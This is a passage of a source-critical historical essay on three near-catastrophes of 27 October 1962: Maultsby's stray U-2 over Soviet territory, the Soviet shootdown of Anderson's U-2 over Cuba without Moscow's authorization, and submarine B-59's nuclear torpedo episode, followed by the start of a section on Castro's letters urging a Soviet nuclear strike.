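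A few minutes after McNamara's call, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, ran upstairs to tell Kennedy that both sides had sent up fighters. Hilsman feared that the Soviets would see the flight as the prelude to a nuclear attack. Kennedy gave a short, bitter laugh and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word."

The remark was unfair to Maultsby, who resented it for the rest of his life. He hadn't missed a message, because nobody had sent him one. His orders were to fly to the North Pole, and he had tried to follow them. Someone in Washington or Nebraska needed to review SAC's routine flights and cancel those that had become too risky, but nobody had been given that job.

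McNamara soon learned that another U-2 had taken off on the same route after Maultsby. He recalled it, halted the sampling flights and demanded a full report from the air force. The air force had not published that report by 2008. SAC's official history of the crisis omits Maultsby's flight, and the history of his unit calls it "100 percent successful".

### Khrushchev's reading of the flight

On 28 October, Khrushchev complained about the intrusion in the message in which he agreed to dismantle his missiles in Cuba. The Soviet news agency TASS released the message in English, so Khrushchev was also writing for the public, although Dobbs calls it private.

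Khrushchev (1962) asked in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* whether the U-2 flight was a provocation. Everything was at combat readiness, he wrote, and an intruding American plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber", which might push the Soviet Union to "a fateful step". He added that the Americans had long announced that they kept nuclear bombers in the air.

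Khrushchev also tried to work out who was responsible. Another U-2 had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin that summer, and Kennedy had blamed bad weather and promised that it would not happen again. Khrushchev said he had believed the explanation because the weather had been bad. But he argued that bad weather could not have carried a plane into Soviet airspace unless someone had ordered it to fly nearby, and he concluded that the flights took place with the Pentagon's knowledge.

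Khrushchev was partly right, since American routines did keep sending aircraft to places where a navigational error could take them over the Soviet Union. But he mistook an accident, on a flight that senior officials had forgotten about, for a Pentagon policy of violating borders. This is the usual error of thinking a rival more centralized than it is, except that Khrushchev did not blame the president. He even praised Kennedy for condemning the U-2 flight that wrecked the Paris summit in 1960, under Eisenhower. Blaming the Pentagon allowed him to protest without accusing the man with whom he was settling the crisis.

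### Why Moscow did not treat it as an attack

The message is weak evidence of how Soviet leaders reacted during the flight, because Khrushchev wrote it when he knew that the plane had gone home and no attack had followed. Most of what is known about Soviet air-defence decisions that day comes from American interceptions and charts, which show the fighters' movements but not who ordered them up, what the local commanders told Moscow or when Khrushchev first heard.

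The local air defences tried to shoot Maultsby down but failed because their fighters could not fly high enough. Soviet missile crews shot down another U-2 over Cuba that same day, so the loss of a second was entirely possible. The Soviets showed restraint only in not treating his flight as the start of a war.

This was probably not a very hard decision. Radar showed a single aircraft over one of the emptiest parts of the country, whereas a real American attack would have involved hundreds of bombers. Moscow was more likely to take the flight for a last reconnaissance before an attack, as Hilsman feared, than for the attack itself. Even in that case, Soviet leaders lost little by waiting to see what the plane did, because one slow plane thousands of miles from Moscow could not destroy their ability to retaliate. They would have had much less time if the warning had been of approaching missiles.

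Maultsby also behaved like a man who was lost. He called for help without using code and eventually broadcast Mayday on the emergency channel. Dobbs presumes that the strange voice on the radio was a Soviet attempt to lure him in. If so, someone on the Soviet side had understood that he did not know where he was. Moscow had seen such mistakes before, in the Sakhalin overflight that summer and in the American attack on the Sukhaya Rechka airfield in 1950, which it had answered with a protest. By the evening of 27 October Khrushchev had also offered terms for a settlement, so he had good reason to want an innocent explanation.

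### Kennedy's answer

Kennedy replied on the afternoon of the 28th, before he had received the official text of Khrushchev's message. In his letter (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*), he explained that the plane carried neither weapons nor cameras and was sampling the air in connection with Soviet nuclear tests. He said the pilot had made "a serious navigational error" in turning south. He regretted the incident and promised that "every precaution" would be taken to prevent another.

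Kennedy's explanation was essentially true but simplified. He wrote that the pilot had called for help immediately and that controllers had guided him back to his home base by the most direct route. Maultsby had actually wandered for some time before he knew where he was, and he glided to a different airfield with his engine off. Kennedy did not mention the fighters or their nuclear missiles, and nothing in Khrushchev's message suggests that he knew of them.

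The letter was a signal that required little sacrifice from Kennedy. He admitted the intrusion within about a day, much faster than Washington had admitted the attack on Sukhaya Rechka, but unlike Washington in that case, he announced no punishment and offered no money. He gave only an explanation and a promise, and he had made a similar promise after Sakhalin. This promise had more substance because the sampling flights had been grounded, but he did not tell Khrushchev about the grounding.

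An assurance without proof was probably enough because Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw the missiles and was not asking for anything more about the Chukotka flight. It would have been harder to believe a day earlier, when the terms were still in dispute. The air force never again let Maultsby fly north of southern Alaska.

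## The shootdown of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba

At about 11:20 a.m. Washington time on 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew in eastern Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals in Havana had ordered the shot after failing to reach their commander. Nobody in Moscow had approved it, but most of President Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had.

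### The rules on firing

The Soviet force in Cuba had S-75 missiles, which Americans called SA-2s, that could hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet. According to HistoryNet, whose account relies partly on what officers said later, the crews had orders to hold their fire unless the Americans attacked. General Pliyev, the Soviet commander, had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes and had not received it. Some of his officers still thought they could use their own judgement if an overflight looked like the start of an attack. Malinovsky, the defence minister, did not settle the matter in his telegram of 22 October, in which he told Pliyev to join the Cuban army in repelling a landing but did not mention reconnaissance planes.

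On 26 October, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an attack within 24 to 72 hours, most probably an air raid on particular targets, according to the text on the teaching site Thinkport. In the same letter he urged a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. The Center for Free Cuba's *Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022) adds that he ordered his artillery to fire on American reconnaissance planes from dawn on the 27th.

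Castro was entitled to order Cuban gunners to fire on American planes. In *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, Castro (1962) explained that he had mobilized 50 anti-aircraft batteries on 24 October to protect the Soviet sites, and that he feared a surprise raid could destroy them. But his order put the Soviet crews in an awkward position, because they were supposed to defend the island jointly with the Cubans, who were now shooting at planes the Soviet crews were not allowed to fire on.

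### Grechko and Garbuz

According to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), Soviet air defences had switched their radars to full combat mode the night before, so they could follow Anderson from the moment he reached Cuba. They called him target 33. In a command post in Havana, Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko, who was responsible for air defence, watched him on a large screen with Major General Leonid Garbuz, one of Pliyev's deputies. Anderson flew south-east to the area around the American naval base at Guantanamo, passed over a battery of Soviet cruise missiles and turned back towards the northern coast.

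Grechko proposed shooting the plane down, and the generals telephoned Pliyev's headquarters. An aide said Pliyev was unavailable. Pliyev had kidney disease and may have been too ill to come to the telephone. The generals tried again as Anderson neared the coast and was about to escape with his photographs, but again nobody could find Pliyev. They thought he would have agreed. "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves," Grechko said, and the missile crew at Banes received the order to destroy target 33.

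Christopher Klein writes in a popular account that only Pliyev could authorize a launch. If Pliyev was still waiting for Moscow's permission, he could not have properly approved this one either. Colonel Grigory Danilevich, who tracked the plane from another command post, remembered the rules differently and said the authorization "was not a clear one". Grechko's remark suggests he knew he was exceeding his authority. By all of these accounts the shot was unauthorized, and it was also insubordinate if the order to hold fire was as clear as HistoryNet reports.

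Much of this story depends on memory.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two missiles of the Soviet 507th Regiment hit the plane | Malinovsky's report of 28 October |
| Moscow disapproved of the shot | Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev, 28 October |
| Cuban gunners had orders to fire | Castro's letter of 28 October |
| Soviet crews had orders to hold fire unless attacked | Later accounts |
| The generals twice failed to reach Pliyev | Later accounts |
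| Grechko gave the order | Later accounts |

The documents support the claim that Moscow did not order the shot. They do not show whether Pliyev was really unreachable, and officers who admired him might have wanted to shield him from blame. But Grechko and Garbuz had little to gain by inventing a story in which they themselves broke the rules.

### Malinovsky's report and rebuke

Malinovsky reported the shootdown to Khrushchev at 10:45 the next morning, Moscow time, more than sixteen hours after it happened. His report, *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962), gives the plane's route, the time it spent over Cuba (an hour and 21 minutes) and the regiment that fired. Malinovsky wrote that the plane was shot down to stop the United States from getting the photographs. He did not say who had given the order or whether that person had the authority to give it, so Khrushchev could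 have taken the shootdown for a routine military decision.

The concern about photographs was genuine, because Anderson had just flown over weapons that the Soviets wanted to hide. But U-2s had been photographing Cuba for two weeks without a loss, so that concern does not explain why the crews fired on this flight. The expectation of an imminent attack, which Malinovsky left out, explains the timing better.

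At four that afternoon Malinovsky telegraphed Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba had been taking shape. In the same telegram he ordered Pliyev to start dismantling the medium-range missiles. At 6:30 Malinovsky referred to an order not to use the S-75s and also banned sending up fighters, so that they would not collide with American planes.

Raymond Garthoff knew of the rebuke before the telegram's release. In a note to his translation of the report, published as Ivanov and Malinovsky's *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), he cites a Russian military history printed in only 30 copies and calls the rebuke mild. It was mild for an act that could have started a war, since Malinovsky criticized Pliyev's timing but did not accuse him of disobedience. Malinovsky may have thought the earlier rules were ambiguous,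 or he may not have known that Pliyev's deputies had acted without him. He also needed Pliyev to carry out an unpopular withdrawal.

The ban on using the missiles did more than the rebuke to prevent another shootdown, because it left nothing for a deputy to interpret. But the Americans knew of neither. Moscow did not disavow the shootdown to Washington or indicate that it had disciplined anyone. A truthful explanation would also have been alarming, since Kennedy would have learned that Soviet generals on an island with nuclear warheads had opened fire without permission.

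### "You shot down one such plane"

Later on 28 October Khrushchev wrote to Castro, asking him to show restraint now that a settlement was near (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*). In the letter he blamed "frenzied military men in the Pentagon" for sending planes to provoke an incident and wreck the agreement. He told Castro, "You shot down one such plane yesterday", although Castro had never done so before.

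Khrushchev may have believed that Cubans had shot down the plane. Cuban guns had been firing all day, and the first news to reach him could have confused their fire with the missile launch. But that morning Malinovsky had addressed a report to him naming the Soviet regiment responsible. Khrushchev dictated the letter to Castro at that day's Presidium meeting, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1962). Malinovsky was there, along with General Ivanov, who had countersigned the report. If Khrushchev had misunderstood, either of them could have corrected him.

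Khrushchev was therefore probably writing "you" to avoid admitting that his own men had shot down the U-2, though he can hardly have hoped to deceive Castro, who knew that Cubans did not operate the S-75s. The wording let him ask for a ceasefire from the Cuban gunners, whom he did not command, without making that admission first. Castro politely declined responsibility for the missile. He replied that he had ordered his artillery to fire, and that the "Soviet military leadership" could tell Khrushchev more about how the plane came down. He agreed to silence his batteries while negotiations lasted.

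### How Washington read the shot

The Joint Chiefs of Staff heard at 2:03 p.m. that Anderson was 30 to 40 minutes overdue, about twenty minutes after Defense Secretary McNamara had rushed out to report Maultsby's disappearance. ExComm did not discuss the loss until late in the afternoon. Kennedy was secretly taping the discussion, and Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. The transcript is therefore much better evidence of what the advisers thought than their memoirs are.

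In the version published in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), President Kennedy first responded that the shootdown was "much of an escalation by them", and McNamara agreed. Kennedy then asked how to reconcile it with Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of the night before, and wondered whether Soviet orders had changed. McNamara said he did not know how to interpret it. CIA director John McCone had no such doubts and spoke of a new Soviet order. Alexis Johnson of the State Department conceded that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but thought a Russian crew firing a missile was "not any accident".

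Johnson was right that the shootdown was no accident, but he overlooked the possibility that someone well below Khrushchev had ordered it. His mistake was understandable, given the order of events. That morning Khrushchev had publicly added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Cuban gunners then opened fire, and a Soviet missile brought down a U-2. Llewellyn Thompson, the group's Soviet expert, concluded that the Soviets had "upped the price" and "upped the action". In fact, Khrushchev had made the demand, Castro had ordered the gunfire and Grechko had ordered the missile launch, each for his own reasons.

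The advisers suspected that Khrushchev might not be fully in charge. Bundy and Thompson suggested that his colleagues in the Kremlin had overruled him, which would explain the two contradictory letters. But they pictured a struggle among Soviet leaders, whose winner would still be giving the orders. Vice President Lyndon Johnson came closest to the truth when he worried that a plan to drop flares over Cuba at night might lead "some crazy Russian captain" to pull a trigger. He was talking about a future flight, and nobody applied the idea to Anderson's.

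### Why Kennedy held back

The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record that on 23 October, before the shootdown, Kennedy approved a procedure for the loss of a U-2. If hostile action had clearly caused the loss, his advisers would recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. Kennedy also authorized McNamara to make the decision if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. McNamara expected eight aircraft to destroy the site within two hours of the shot.

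By the time ExComm discussed the loss, those two hours had long passed. Bundy asked whether they could hit the site that night, and McNamara said it was too late. The slow news, which had been a danger in Maultsby's case, gave Kennedy time to think. McNamara still wanted to destroy the site the next morning. He favoured announcing the shootdown that evening, partly because "we want an excuse" for the raid. If Kennedy had been out of reach that day, McNamara might have had the authority to order the attack himself.

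Kennedy seemed at first to accept a raid, but he saw less use in it as he considered it further. Destroying one site would not protect the next U-2, which would have to fly within range of the others. Fighter escorts would not do much for the low-level planes either, since a pilot had little chance against a small gun on the ground. Kennedy did not want to "sort of half do it". The effective alternative was to destroy all the missile sites, and McNamara thought a large air attack was almost certain to lead to an invasion. He also expected the Soviets to respond by attacking the American missiles in Turkey, and thought NATO would then have to strike back.

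Kennedy wanted Khrushchev's reply before ordering an attack. He had a letter on its way to Moscow, and U Thant, the UN secretary-general, was trying to arrange a halt to work on the bases. He also believed that most people would consider Khrushchev's proposed missile trade fair. If the record showed that the United States had invaded Cuba when it could have traded, he said, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

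Kennedy held back for these reasons even though he believed that Moscow had probably ordered the shot deliberately. His restraint did not depend on guessing that Grechko had ordered it without Moscow's approval.

Kennedy had only postponed the decision. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), that evening he approved calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 men. If the Cubans or Soviets fired on Sunday's flights and no satisfactory answer came from Moscow or U Thant, he was inclined to destroy all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. Blight comments that Kennedy went to bed knowing he would not go to war, which is possible, but the transcript doesn't establish it.

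According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, General Taylor returned from the White House and asked the other Joint Chiefs whether to destroy a missile site. General LeMay, the air force chief, said no, because the United States had "little to gain and a lot to lose". General Wheeler of the army agreed and feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. This differs from HistoryNet's account, which describes LeMay complaining in disgust that Kennedy had lost his nerve. The chiefs did want to attack Cuba, and that afternoon they had recommended an all-out air attack by Monday, followed by an invasion. But they shared Kennedy's dislike of a small reprisal that would invite a response and leave the other sites intact.

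### Robert Kennedy's talk with Dobrynin

At 7:45 that evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone at the Justice Department. The fullest contemporary account is the report Dobrynin sent home afterwards, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962).

Robert Kennedy began by saying that the loss of Anderson's plane had put the president under strong pressure to let American aircraft return fire, and that once they did, a chain reaction would be very hard to stop. He warned that if the United States bombed the missile bases, the Soviet Union would respond somewhere in Europe, and millions would die. He added, as if in passing, that there were many unreasonable people "among the generals, and not only among the generals", who were "itching for a fight".

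Robert Kennedy was more upset than Dobrynin had ever seen him. He offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets stopped work on the bases and made the weapons unusable under international inspection. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy said the president would remove the missiles there in four or five months if Moscow kept this secret. He wanted an answer on Sunday but called this a request, "not an ultimatum".

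The National Security Archive prints this cable beside later versions of the conversation. Khrushchev gave a much more dramatic account of Dobrynin's report in the memoirs he dictated after his fall from power. He recalled Dobrynin reporting that the president feared the military might "overthrow him and seize power" if the crisis went on much longer, and that the American army could get out of control. In the cable, Dobrynin reports that the situation may get out of control and that the generals are pressing the president, but he doesn't mention a possible coup or any threat to disobey orders.

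Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought that Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it. Khrushchev may also have misremembered it, since he was paraphrasing years later. His version suited him, because it presented a retreat under American pressure as a favour to an endangered president. His conduct in 1962 suggests that he did not believe then that Kennedy was in such danger. He accepted a secret promise about Turkey that Kennedy would need months to keep, and that promise would have been worth little if the army was about to depose Kennedy.

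Robert Kennedy's own memoir is not a reliable check. It leaves out the generals and says his brother had already planned to remove the missiles from Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" statement that the removal was part of the deal.

The pressure Robert Kennedy described was real, but he blamed the military for some that came from civilians. He told Dobrynin that the military was demanding that American planes return fire. In ExComm, McNamara, McCone and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, had argued for retaliation, while Taylor was willing at the nine o'clock meeting to skip the next day's low-level flights. Nothing on the tapes suggests that the president doubted his generals would obey him. By citing the military's demands, his brother gave Khrushchev a reason to hurry and let him make concessions to a reasonable president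 instead of to American threats. It is unclear whether Robert Kennedy did this deliberately or because he was exhausted and frightened, and both may be true.

### Whether fear of losing control hastened the settlement

Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles the next day, and many writers have connected the announcement with Anderson's death. Khrushchev's son Sergei told HistoryNet that the shootdown affected his father profoundly, because such an incident could take matters out of the leaders' hands. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Thomas Blanton thinks that both leaders stepped back because of a "mutual sense of events spinning out of control".

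The order of events limits how much the shootdown can explain. On 26 October, Khrushchev had offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and he had also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey before ExComm heard about Anderson. Kennedy had been arguing since the morning of the shootdown that this exchange would look fair. Bundy and Blight's transcript shows that ExComm had also drafted its reply to Khrushchev before learning of the loss, although Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the opposite impression. The advisers already felt that time was short because work on the missile sites was continuing day and night.

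The shootdown made delay look more dangerous. It gave Robert Kennedy a concrete example for his warning about a chain reaction, and Sunday's reconnaissance flights could now force a decision on Monday. Khrushchev had less reason to bargain for another few days over a public trade, and he settled for a secret one. He may also have been uneasy about his own forces, since Malinovsky's report reached him on the morning he gave way. But the report presented the shot as a sensible military measure, and in that day's documents Khrushchev accused only men in the Pentagon of recklessness.

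## Submarine B-59 and its nuclear torpedo

On the evening of 27 October 1962, about nine hours after Anderson's death, the Soviet submarine B-59 ran out of battery power and surfaced among American destroyers south-west of Bermuda. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer on board, helped stop him. Many people now credit Arkhipov with preventing a nuclear war.

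### The voyage

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia on 1 October to set up a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade. He and Savitsky held the same rank, but Arkhipov was the senior officer aboard. Savitsky had taken command of B-59 just before it sailed and hardly knew the crew, according to Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* (Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis), a Russian naval history.

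On 23 October Moscow told the submarines to stop short of Cuba and keep watch in assigned areas. It broadcast to them at midnight Moscow time, four in the afternoon local time, so a captain who wanted his orders had to raise an antenna in daylight with American aircraft nearby. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, reports that at least one crew asked for a later broadcast and did not get it. Sending messages was also difficult, and B-36, another of the four submarines, needed 48 attempts to get one report through.

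The boats were also built for cold water, and the temperature inside reached 45–50°C, and over 60°C near the engines. Each man got about a cup of fresh water a day. A diesel submarine must come up regularly to run the engines that recharge its batteries, but B-59 could seldom do this for long before it detected an aircraft's radar and had to dive. By 27 October its batteries were nearly flat, carbon dioxide was building up and men were fainting.

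### What the captains could do with the torpedo

The Russian records of the mission were still secret in 2022, so most of what is known about the orders comes from officers' memories. Nikolai Shumkov commanded B-130 and had fired nuclear torpedoes in tests. In an interview that Komarov quotes, he said that only the defence minister could order their use. The captain would have received the order by radio, and his political officer would have rechecked the decoded text before anyone fired.

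The National Security Archive (2012) reports looser, oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine, above or below the waterline. Drent doubts this version, which he knew from Peter Huchthausen's book *October Fury*. Huchthausen presents it in invented dialogue, and later in the book a captain opens sealed instructions that reserve the decision for Moscow.

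In a 1997 talk in Moscow, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov quoted one written clause that allowed captains to use conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief, "or in case of an armed attack". The clause mentions only conventional weapons, which suggests that a stricter rule covered the nuclear torpedo and supports Shumkov's account. But Shumkov's memory was not perfect, since he also said that ordinary torpedoes always needed an order from the commander-in-chief, whereas the clause makes an exception for self-defence.

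### The rule of three officers

In the popular story, Savitsky could fire only if three officers agreed, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* applies the rule to every submarine in the group, while The Past's *Cuban missile crisis* says two officers decided on the other boats and three on B-59. Arms Control Wonk called the decision a "vote". Svetlana Savranskaya, the National Security Archive's specialist on Russia, has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

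There is little evidence that Savitsky needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, to fire the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov did not mention such a rule when he explained why B-59 held its fire, nor did Shumkov when he described the launch procedure. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, recalled that Savitsky consulted the two men, but Orlov did not say that Savitsky needed their consent. Belief in the rule may come from that conversation, or from the political officer's duty to check a message from Moscow. As the senior man on board, Arkhipov could influence Savitsky without a formal veto.

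### Signalling with explosives

The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed way for a warship to contact a submerged submarine. On 23 October Defense Secretary McNamara told the navy to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. The navy devised a procedure in which a ship would drop four or five small explosive charges and the submarine was then to surface heading east. The navy used practice depth charges the size of hand grenades, which it considered harmless. When McNamara explained this to ExComm the next morning, Robert Kennedy noted that "those few minutes were the time of greatest worry to the President" (printed in Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

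The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received it. Drent, following Huchthausen, writes that Moscow included it in the submarine broadcast of 25 October and that B-59 picked it up. Komarov points out that B-59 surfaced heading east, in line with the procedure, and wonders whether this was a coincidence. It could easily have been, because heading east also took the submarine away from Cuba.

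The captains' denial is more convincing. They had little reason to lie, and men who knew the signal would have been less likely to mistake it for an attack. Moscow may never have passed the notice on, or B-59 may have missed it while hiding from aircraft.

Even a captain who had read the notice might have been confused, because American aircraft had also been setting off explosions in the water to locate submarines by the echo. The destroyer Beale dropped five practice charges at 4:59 p.m. on the 27th, and when B-59 did not respond, two more destroyers joined in. By 5:33 they had dropped at least fifteen. John Peterson, who served on the Beale, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the men below. He also recalled that his crew packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so they would sink close to the submarine before exploding.

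### Orlov's account: an order under water

Orlov's account, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, appeared in a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. Orlov compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. A louder blast came after about four hours, and Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to prepare it. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and promised to sink the Americans even if B-59's crew died too. He then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

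Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Shumkov added that Orlov could not have been close enough to overhear a discussion between Savitsky and Arkhipov. But Shumkov was on another submarine, and he and his colleagues had the brigade's reputation to protect.

Anatoly Leonenko, who headed B-59's torpedo department, remembered a different order. In the text Komarov prints, Leonenko says that before the submarine surfaced, Savitsky sent him aft to prepare the stern tubes, which held conventional torpedoes for self-defence. One of the torpedo men objected that this meant war and that they ought to be at home, where their fiancées were waiting. Leonenko swore at the men, and they prepared the tubes.

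Peace News, summarizing the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, counts Leonenko among the witnesses to a nuclear order given while the submarine was submerged. Leonenko's own text does not support this. Orlov may have heard about the order for the stern tubes and later remembered it as a nuclear one. Orlov could still be right, because a special officer looked after the nuclear torpedo, and Savitsky could have spoken to that officer without Leonenko's knowledge.

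### On the conning tower

B-59 surfaced at about 8:50 p.m. Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signalman climbed to the bridge at the top of the conning tower. Arkhipov recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and firing more than 300 cannon shells. He said the lights blinded Savitsky, who "could not even understand what was happening". Once the men could see again, they realized the aircraft were firing past the submarine.

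Arkhipov never mentioned his own actions. He said that Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had really been aiming at it.

According to Leonenko, Savitsky did order the dive and told the crew to prepare tubes 1 and 2. The nuclear torpedo was in tube 1. The signalman then got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, which delayed Savitsky because a captain leaves the bridge last. Meanwhile, Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was signalling with a lamp, and he cancelled the dive.

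Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, gave Savranskaya much the same account in 2012. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

| Witness | Where he was | When he places the danger | What he says Savitsky ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59; whether he could hear the order is disputed | Before surfacing | Make the nuclear torpedo ready |
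| Leonenko | On B-59, below the bridge | After surfacing | Dive; prepare tubes 1 and 2 |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge with Savitsky | After surfacing | Nothing, because he was too dazed |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | Dive; prepare the nuclear torpedo |

Orlov, Leonenko and Ketov agree that Savitsky feared an attack, gave an order about torpedoes and then drew back. Arkhipov was the only one of the four on the bridge, and he had a motive to play the episode down. He was furious that a newspaper had reported it in 1995, and considered the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The dive he imagined closely resembles what Leonenko and Ketov describe, so he was probably hinting at a real event.

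Leonenko's account also has a weakness. He says the gunfire drowned out voices in the control room, so he may have learned of Savitsky's words only afterwards.

American evidence supports part of the story. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the destroyer Cony, remembered a Neptune patrol aircraft dropping incendiary devices that gave off blinding flashes to light its photographs. He also remembered his captain having him signal an apology. The Soviet officers may have taken some of the flashes for gunfire. Drent rejects the reports of shooting because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns, but this does not rule out shots from a Neptune.

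No document records Savitsky's order. Komarov explains that the navy routinely destroyed the rough logs, and that a captain was unlikely to have entered a breach of the nuclear rules in the fair copy. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 also omits the incident. The National Security Archive thinks the commanders meant to keep it secret. That is plausible, but they may also have left it out because they thought nothing important had happened.

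### What each side could tell

The Americans thought the submarine they were pressuring carried only conventional weapons, and none of them knew that a frightened captain might respond with a nuclear explosion. They took some precautions in case of a fight. Komarov notes that the destroyers kept their anti-submarine weapons ready for immediate use while they dropped the charges.

Savitsky could not ask Moscow whether a war had started, and he knew about the crisis only from snatches of American radio. Arkhipov said the crews learned how close the war had been only when they got home, where an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

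If Savitsky had taken the gunfire for an attack, he would have been allowed to fire a conventional torpedo under the clause that Arkhipov quoted. He could have sunk a destroyer without disobeying orders, on a day when Soviet missiles had already killed an American pilot. Khrushchev was by then looking for a settlement and would not have wanted such an attack.

Firing the nuclear torpedo would have broken the rule as Shumkov remembered it, and would not have met the condition in the reported oral instructions, since B-59's hull had not been breached. But a captain who believed he was already at war, and who could not reach Moscow, might have thought he was doing his duty. If he had fired, Khrushchev could have truthfully said that he had not ordered the attack, but Kennedy would have had little reason to believe him. Three days earlier, Khrushchev had told an American in Moscow that his submarines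 would sink American ships if they started searching Soviet ships.

### Did Arkhipov prevent a nuclear war?

Savitsky probably called for a dive and for torpedoes, and Arkhipov probably talked him out of it. But more would have had to happen before a launch. Savitsky asked for two tubes at once, and since B-59 had only one nuclear torpedo, he may have wanted whatever was loaded. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* points out that the warhead needed some preparation, which would have given him time to calm down and others time to object.

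A captain could order a nuclear torpedo prepared without intending to fire it. According to Huchthausen's book, Shumkov gave such an order on B-130 to impress his political officer. The officer responsible for the weapon protested that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky also had destroyers very close to him, so firing the torpedo would have endangered his own crew.

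Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered a nuclear explosion among the destroyers with nuclear weapons. Its aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have limited the reply to the sea or concluded that Khrushchev had started the war.

Thomas Blanton's remark that Arkhipov "saved the world" goes beyond the evidence. Arkhipov most likely stopped a dive during which the exhausted captain, Savitsky, might have fired on American ships, possibly with a nuclear weapon. He also had help from the American captain who sent the apology, the sailor stuck in the hatch, and Savitsky himself, who listened to him.

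## Castro, Moscow and the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from Cuba

Nearly a hundred Soviet tactical nuclear warheads were in Cuba when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his longer-range missiles on 28 October 1962. Moscow at first meant to leave the warheads there, and may have meant to hand them to the Cubans eventually. It decided in November to remove them, after its dealings with Fidel Castro went badly. Castro was an ally who ran his own government, so he could defy Khrushchev's wishes without being insubordinate, and Khrushchev could not dismiss him.

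### Castro's letter

At two in the morning on 27 October the Cuban president, Osvaldo Dorticós, telephoned the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, to say that Castro was on his way. Castro stayed until seven, dictating a letter to Khrushchev over and over. Alekseev (1962), in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, recalled that Castro's phrasing was so intricate that he finally asked whether Castro wanted the Soviet Union to strike first with nuclear weapons. Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should not wait for an American first strike and should "erase them from the face of the earth". He thought there was only a 5 percent chance that the Americans would not attack.

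In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated 26 October, Castro (1962) wrote that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

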